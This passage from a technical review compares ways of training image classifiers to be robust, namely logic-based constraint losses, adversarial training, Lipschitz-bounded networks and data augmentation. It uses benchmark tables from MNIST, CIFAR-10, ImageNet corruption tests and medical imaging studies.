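where p sets how sharply the rule favours one part. As p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two losses and "or" approaches the smaller. At any finite p, both parts keep some gradient. The price is that "A and A" has a loss of a + log(2)/p, which is 0.14 more than a at p = 5.

### A usable loss for CR

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, used this logic to train networks for CR. Their formula requires the true class to score at least as high as every class, including itself, which gives

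(1/p) · log Σᵢ exp(p · (f_i(x) − f_y(x)))

For the earlier scores of 1.0 for the true class and 3.0 and 1.4 for the rivals, the loss at p = 5 is 2.00, almost exactly the gap between the true class and its strongest rival. If the true class's score rises to 3.1, CR holds at that input by a margin of 0.1. DL2's loss is then zero, but the QLL loss is still 0.095, so training continues to widen the margin.

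At p = 1, this loss equals the cross-entropy. At p = 5, it is one fifth of the cross-entropy computed after multiplying every score by 5. For CR, training with the new loss is therefore close to ordinary adversarial training, and at p = 1 it matches the control in the 2021 experiment. The logic produces losses that differ more from ordinary adversarial training for other formulas, especially those that contain "or".

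The researchers trained small convolutional networks on MNIST at ε = 0.2 and repeated each experiment five times. They attacked every network twice, once with a loss from the logic used in its training and once with the QLL loss. They then gave Marabou 30 seconds per query to prove CR on randomly selected test images. The table gives average percentages for four of the methods. Gödel logic is the fuzzy logic in which an "and" is only as true as its less true part.

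| Training | Clean accuracy | CR under own attack | CR under QLL attack | CR proved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | n/a | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel logic | 97.5 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 | 23.1 | 10.4 | 26.4 |
| QLL, p = 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 | 46.0 | 30.0 |

QLL raised the share of images with a proof of CR from zero to 46.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points between runs, and reduced clean accuracy by 1.5 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the proved share was 23.2% with QLL and zero with both ordinary training and DL2. CR therefore has a usable constraint loss, contrary to the earlier study's claim.

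DL2's 10.4% on MNIST has a standard deviation of 21.6 points. One run near 49% and four near zero would produce these figures, so DL2 may occasionally work well but is unreliable.

An attack can make a network look more robust than it is when it shares the weaknesses of the training loss. The network trained with Gödel logic appeared to withstand attack on 94.7% of images, but a better attack loss reduced this to 0.3%. The same problem, hidden gradients, made some published defences look effective. For the QLL network, the two attacks differed only in random variation and gave almost identical results.

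The experiment lacks an important comparison with standard adversarial training. Flinkow and colleagues included only ordinary networks with no robust training as a baseline. Adversarial training might have produced much of the same gain, since its loss is so similar to the QLL loss for CR. The experiment does show that QLL is a better choice for CR than DL2 or the fuzzy logics on networks this small.

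### Easy and hard constraints

The 2026 study also trained networks for SCR. Because SCR is a single comparison, with no "and" or "or", the only relevant difference between the losses is that DL2 stops at zero and QLL does not. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the verifier proved SCR for 24.2% of images after DL2 training and 93.4% after QLL training. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.2, the figures were 15.2% and 99.0%.

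These percentages are much higher than those for CR, but the networks again used raw scores. Raising all the scores together would satisfy SCR without reducing accuracy, and the MNIST network's clean accuracy was within 0.1 points of the ordinary network's. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that SCR on raw scores does not prevent the label from changing. They call CR the stronger property, whereas the 2022 study ranked SCR as stronger. On raw scores, neither property implies the other.

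Other formulas express knowledge that none of the four definitions can. One required the network to score the true class of each clothing image above every footwear class, and the true class of each footwear image above every clothing class, throughout a ball of radius 0.1. This is a weaker version of CR, since the network may still confuse a shirt with a coat. Marabou proved it for 31.0% of Fashion-MNIST images after DL2 training. After QLL training, the share was 87.2% at p = 5 and 97.4% at p = 1, so p also needs tuning.

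A harder constraint involved photographs of dice. The network had to report which faces were visible, and the formula required exactly one face from each opposite pair, because opposite faces can't be seen at once. Even with QLL, the verifier proved this for only 14.7% of the test images, compared with 6.2% after ordinary training. The dataset had only 272 training images, which may be part of the reason.

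No theorem yet connects a low training loss with a proof of robustness for the whole ball. Capucci and colleagues have proved part of the connection: for formulas without "for every", a loss of ℓ corresponds to a degree of truth of exp(−ℓ), so a loss of 0 means a degree of 1 and a loss of 2 means about 0.14. Their result doesn't cover robustness, which is a statement about every input in the ball, and Flinkow and colleagues have no bound that would let an engineer infer robustness from the loss without running the verifier.

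## How do the three methods compare on standard image benchmarks?

The networks in the previous section were small. For the larger networks with the best benchmark results, researchers usually evaluate each training method with a different measure: accuracy under attack for adversarial training, certified accuracy for Lipschitz-bounded networks, and accuracy on corrupted images for data augmentation.

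### The best scores for each method

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. Its best-known track uses CIFAR-10 and lets each pixel value change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024 as the top entry on this track. Its empirical robust accuracy is about 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on about 300 million generated images and chose its size with a scaling law, a formula that predicts robust accuracy from the resources used in training.

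The training loss explains little of this result. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used the same attack and ε on the much smaller ResNet-18 and reports 48.2% for PGD training, 49.0% for TRADES and 49.2% for its own new method. Pan reached 50.5% with one-step attacks and by resetting the weights. These four methods are within about two points of each other, while the record is more than 20 points higher. Training data matters as well as network size. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks rank 5th and 43rd on the leaderboard, and the higher-ranked one was trained on millions of generated images.

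Robustness still reduces clean accuracy at this scale. The robust CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) compares under ℓ∞ have clean accuracies between 82% and 94%, while its ordinary reference network reaches 99.4%. A substantial gap remains when the ordinary network has the same architecture as the robust one.

Among the Lipschitz-bounded networks compared here, LipNeXt, a design by Hu and colleagues that replaces convolutions with pixel shifts, has the strongest results. The table compares it with two earlier designs, AOL and BRONet, on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three ℓ2 radii.

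| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Clean (%) | 36/255 (%) | 72/255 (%) | 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
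| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without generated images, AOL has the highest score at the largest radius and the lowest clean accuracy, so the ranking depends on the radius.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for each of two radii. The network for radius 36/255 had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%, and the network for radius 1 had 41.0% and 22.4%. They report improvements over earlier work of 3 points at the smaller radius and 8 at the larger. But BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with generated images, had already reached a certified accuracy of 40.7% at 36/255, so the improvement over BRONet at that radius is only half a point.

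Adding parameters improves certified robustness only if the architecture can make use of them. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an older architecture with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at a perturbation radius of 36/255, while LipNeXt certified 32.0% with 64 million parameters.

The usual test for data augmentation is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, at five strengths. The mean corruption error (mCE) is a network's error on each kind of corruption divided by that of AlexNet, an older network, then averaged across all 15. A score of 100 matches AlexNet, and lower is better. In their 2026 study, Yang and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet-C̄, a set of ten other corruptions.

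| Network and training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50, TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern recipe | 84.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

Every kind of augmentation in the table raised clean accuracy, unlike adversarial and Lipschitz training. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and TrivialAugment applies one random operation to each image. The modern recipes combine stronger augmentation with better optimisation.

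TrivialAugment is the best of the three single augmentations on ImageNet-C and the worst on ImageNet-C̄, so which augmentation appears most robust depends on the corruptions in the test set. The results of Yang and colleagues' method, which favours the early filters that react least to corruption, also depend on the test set. Adding it to AugMix lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8 to 68.1 but raised it on ImageNet-C̄ from 74.8 to 75.4. Adding it to ConvNeXt-Base lowered the ImageNet-C mCE to 50.7. These networks are moderate-sized, so the figures are probably not the best achieved.

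### An ℓ∞ ball twelve times as far across

LipNeXt's 81.7% is higher than the 74% of the best adversarially trained network, but the two figures are for very different sets of perturbed images. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times the 36/255 that LipNeXt certifies. The table makes this conversion for the common settings, assuming ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels.

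| Dataset and ball | Furthest ℓ2 distance in the ball | Largest equal change to every value (brightness levels) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 108/255 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 36/255 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.1 | 4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, 1 | 1 | 0.66 |

A radius of 1 on ImageNet allows almost the same change per value as a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values.

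The ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 each contain perturbations that the other doesn't, so robustness in one doesn't imply robustness in the other. For example, changing a single value by 36 levels stays within the ℓ2 ball but leaves the ℓ∞ ball.

The type of evidence also differs. The 81.7% is a lower bound on the share of images that satisfy classification robustness (CR) in the small ball, while the 74% is an upper bound on that share in the other ball. The ImageNet-C score averages errors over a fixed set of corrupted images without searching for the worst one, so it does not bound CR. These scores can't be converted into one another, so a comparison of the methods has to test their networks in the same way.

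### The same architecture under the same attack

Chiron and colleagues ran such a test while developing LiST, their method for adjusting the Lipschitz bound L during training. They trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked each one with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. For the Lipschitz-bounded networks, they also computed certificates at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Training | Clean (%) | Correct under attack at 0.5 (%) | Certified at 0.14 (%) |
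|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 0.3 | none |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.0 | 61.9 | none |
| Lipschitz-bounded, L = 4 | 78.2 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Lipschitz-bounded, L = 32 | 86.7 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
| Lipschitz-bounded, L = 128 | 88.6 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST with a margin offset of 3 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

The margin offset subtracts 3 from the true class's logit during training, so the network has to widen the margin to compensate.

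Adversarial training gave the best protection against the attack. The Lipschitz-bounded network with L = 32 had nearly the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained network, but its accuracy on attacked images was 20 points lower. The most robust Lipschitz-bounded network was 9 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network on attacked images and 10 points less accurate on clean images. However, the Lipschitz-bounded networks provide robustness certificates.

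Those certificates can greatly understate a network's robustness. With L = 128, the margin rule certified fewer than 1% of images at 0.14, yet AutoAttack at 0.5 failed on about a third of the images. Limiting L made the network much harder to attack than an ordinary one, but the bound was too loose to prove it.

The choice of L can affect results enough to be mistaken for a difference between methods. Without the offset, LiST reached an L of 34.7 when trained on 50,000 images and 15.7 when trained on 10,000. With less data, clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%, but certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%. This is because the networks were at different points on the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, not because extra data made certification harder. Certified accuracy is also sensitive to details of training, since another LiST experiment on the full dataset, also without the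 offset, gave 34.5%.

The networks also differed in how far users can trust their reported probabilities. The adversarially trained network's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 7.6 points on average. With LiST, which adjusts L to remove this kind of error, the difference was at most 0.2 points.

### Attacks in a norm the network never trained on

The robustness gained from adversarial training carries over to other norms to a useful degree. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, then attacked them with PGD under three norms. The radii were 8/255 for ℓ∞, 128/255 for ℓ2, and 2,000/255 for ℓ1, which is the sum of the absolute changes. All the networks, including the ordinary one, were trained on randomly cropped and flipped images.

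| Training | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ attack (%) | ℓ2 attack (%) | ℓ1 attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | 0.04 | 40.8 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 52.8 | 63.7 | 51.0 |
| TRADES | 81.4 | 53.2 | 62.4 | 49.7 |
| MART | 79.6 | 51.9 | 61.4 | 52.4 |

MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. The ordinary network's 40.8% suggests that the ℓ1 attack was fairly weak.

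Training on ℓ∞ attacks also improved accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, although the ℓ2 ball allows a single value to change by 128 levels, 16 times the limit in training. Each of the three adversarial methods comes first in at least one column. The ranking depends on the ball, and a difference of one or two points in a single column is weak evidence of a difference in general robustness.

Augmentation alone did not stop attacks. The ordinary network, trained with crops and flips, reached 94.4% accuracy on clean images but 0% under the ℓ∞ attack. Noise augmentation did hardly better in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

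### Noise, fog and contrast

Early evidence was mixed on whether adversarial training helps with ordinary image damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* argued that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the distance to the nearest error, so moving the boundary farther from the image should help against both noise and attacks. Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast.

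They traced the difference to spatial frequency. Noise alters fine detail, while fog and changes in contrast alter broad patterns of light and dark. Training against fine-grained changes teaches a network to rely more on the broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disrupt.

A calculation with distances supports the same conclusion. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from a CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 moves the image by about 2.2 in total, but typically by only 0.04 towards the boundary, because its direction is random. Crossing the boundary would take noise more than 12 standard deviations from its mean in that direction. Halving the contrast of an image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 moves it by 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5, always in the same direction for that image. Adversarial training at a radius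 of 0.5 does not constrain the network's predictions that far from the image.

Part of the disagreement was about tuning. Kireev and colleagues showed in 2021 that adversarial training can be a strong baseline against common corruptions if its radius is tuned for them. The best radius for attacks isn't necessarily the best for corruptions, since a larger radius lowers clean accuracy more, and the network loses that accuracy on corrupted images too.

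Later results are consistent with this. In the traffic-sign experiment described earlier, adversarial training on individual pixels did worse in heavy rain than ordinary training. Adversarial training can help when it searches over more suitable changes. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, discrete adversarial training, which works with a compressed code for the image instead of changing its pixels freely, raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 41.1%. Their own method reached 42.7%, and 46.3% with strong augmentation.

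There is much less evidence for Lipschitz training. Usama and Chang's penalty improved accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but the training also used Gaussian noise. Certificates at a radius of 36/255 don't cover changes as large as those in the calculation above, where the noise moves an image about 16 times that far and the change in contrast about 39 times. A low Lipschitz constant might still help at those distances, but that has to be tested on damaged images.

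### A Lipschitz penalty under PGD

A network trained with a Lipschitz constraint loss has no guaranteed bound, so its robustness also has to be measured with attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports such measurements for a two-stage classifier. A network φ turns the image into a short list of numbers, its embedding, and a second stage, the head, assigns a class. In one version, the head stores one example image per class, called a prototype, and picks the class whose prototype has the embedding nearest to that of the input image.

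For such a head, the distance within which the embedding can move without changing the class is at least

r = ½ ( ‖φ(x) − φ(w⁻)‖ − ‖φ(x) − φ(w⁺)‖ )

where w⁺ is the prototype of the correct class and w⁻ is the nearest other prototype. If φ has a Lipschitz constant of L, the image itself can move by at least r/L. For example, with distances of 6 and 2, r is 2, and L = 0.5 gives an input radius of 4.

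Khan and colleagues tried to keep L low by comparing each training image with one noisy copy and penalising φ if the embedding moved more than 0.032 times as far as the image. They trained φ with and without this penalty, and combined each version with three heads: an ordinary linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained for a wide margin) and the prototypes.

The effect was largest on MNIST. Under PGD with ε = 0.2, the network with the penalty and the prototype head classified about 53% of images correctly, while every network without the penalty had close to zero accuracy. Clean accuracy stayed at 98%. Adversarial training gives far more robustness on the same dataset. Mądry and colleagues' network classified 89.3% of images correctly under a longer attack with a larger ε of 0.3.

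The gains on colour images were small or uncertain. The table gives clean accuracy with the prototype head and the average ℓ2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed to alter the predicted class. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean: no penalty (%) | Clean: penalty (%) | Change needed: no penalty | Change needed: penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 98.1 | 1.57 | 2.93 |
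| CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 76.5 | 0.194 | 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4 | 67.2 | 0.387 | 0.414 |

For the linear heads on CIFAR-10, the paper's results section reports a clear benefit from the penalty under small attacks, but its discussion section says there was none.

The most likely reason for the weak results is that training never came close to the desired L. At the end of training, 95% of the sampled pairs on CIFAR-10 still violated the limit, compared with 25% on MNIST. The average slope on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, two and a half times the target. When Khan and colleagues gave the penalty ten times the weight, violations on CIFAR-10 fell to 40%, but clean accuracy fell to 67% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on Imagenette.

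The penalty also applied only to φ, so a network could satisfy it by shrinking the embedding and using larger weights in the linear head, without making the classifier more robust. In Chiron and colleagues' networks, the bound covers the whole network from image to logits, and the certificate takes the margin into account. The two studies therefore differ partly in how they define the constraint. Khan and colleagues limited the slope of an internal layer near the training images, while Chiron and colleagues limited the slope of the entire network everywhere.

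Khan and colleagues report that in their early experiments they included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss used for the attack, which is an easy mistake to repeat. The attack then worked partly by increasing the penalty instead of changing the predicted class, so the network looked much more robust than it was. Even the corrected attacks used only one random start, and the study did not include AutoAttack, so the 53% may be too high.

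### Augmentation inside adversarial training

The three methods act on different parts of training, so an engineer can combine them. Rice and colleagues found in 2020 that augmentation did not improve on early stopping in adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues reported in 2021 that augmentation can help if training also keeps a running average of the weights. The two results need not conflict, since the second depends on this averaging. In Pan's comparison of ResNet-18 networks, multi-step PGD training with averaged weights scored highest under AutoAttack, but it takes several times as much computation as the next-best method.

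Generated images are a more powerful kind of augmentation than altered copies of training images because they can be entirely new. They address the shortage of data that Prach and Lampert identified, and they help both Lipschitz-bounded and adversarially trained networks.

The CIFAR-10 results for LipNeXt show the effects of training data and network size separately. Without generated images, increasing the parameters from 64 to 256 million raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to robust overfitting. The next table shows how the scores changed when they trained the larger network with generated images as well, and then when they doubled its size.

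| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add generated images (256 million parameters) | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| Double the parameters, with generated images | +4.5 | +2.5 | +0.6 | +0.9 |

More data helped most at large radii, and a larger network helped most on clean images. More data also made the network's design matter less. With generated images, BRONet came within one point of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at every radius, using about a quarter of the parameters. Those images raised BRONet's score by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12 points at 108/255. Comparing a Lipschitz-bounded network trained with generated data to one trained without it therefore mostly measures the effect of the data.

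### Attacks and contrast in medical scans

A combined loss can also aim at two definitions at once. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, wanted networks that withstand both attacks and changes in contrast, which differ between scanners. Their method, RTDA, starts from AugMix and makes one of the two altered images adversarial. For an image x̂ with label y, an augmented copy a and an attacked copy x′, the loss is

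ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · JS( f(x̂), f(a), f(x′) )

The first term trains the network to give the right class for the attacked copy, which pushes it towards CR. The second trains it to give similar outputs for all three images, as standard robustness (SR) requires. An earlier method, RobustAugMix, used the same second term but computed the first on the clean image. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues moved the first term to the attacked image because RobustAugMix lost too much accuracy under attack.

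The comparison used chest X-rays, mammograms and lung ultrasound, with 20-step PGD attacks. For clean and contrast-shifted images, the metric was the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The score is lower when predictions are accurate and suitably confident.

On X-rays, adversarial training alone was the most robust to strong attacks, 3 to 5 points ahead of RTDA, but it was sensitive to higher contrast. Plain contrast augmentation and AugMix handled higher contrast best but were less robust to attacks. Only RTDA combined good Brier scores on both clean and high-contrast images with high accuracy under attack. Yin and colleagues had seen the same pattern in photographs, and the X-ray results also show that one loss can address both weaknesses.

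Results on the other datasets were more mixed. On ultrasound images, RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy under the strongest attack, while RobustAugMix fell to around 30%. But RTDA lost some accuracy on clean images, never beat adversarial training under attack, and handled contrast shifts less well than AugMix. On mammograms, RTDA led under most attacks, while adversarial training was usually no more than 5 points better than ordinary training.

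The mammogram result may reflect the training settings more than the method. The researchers trained with an ε of only 0.15, but the ordinary network's accuracy did not drop below 50% until ε reached 5. Adversarial training with such small perturbations would do little to change the network. The researchers also chose the other training settings for the ordinary network and reused them for every method, which may have favoured some methods over others.

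The contrast test was easier than a real change of scanner because the augmented networks had trained on the same kind of contrast change, though the adversarially trained network had not. The experiment shows that a network can learn to withstand a known shift and an attack together. It does not show whether the network would also withstand an unanticipated shift, and the reversal between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C̄ gives reason for caution.
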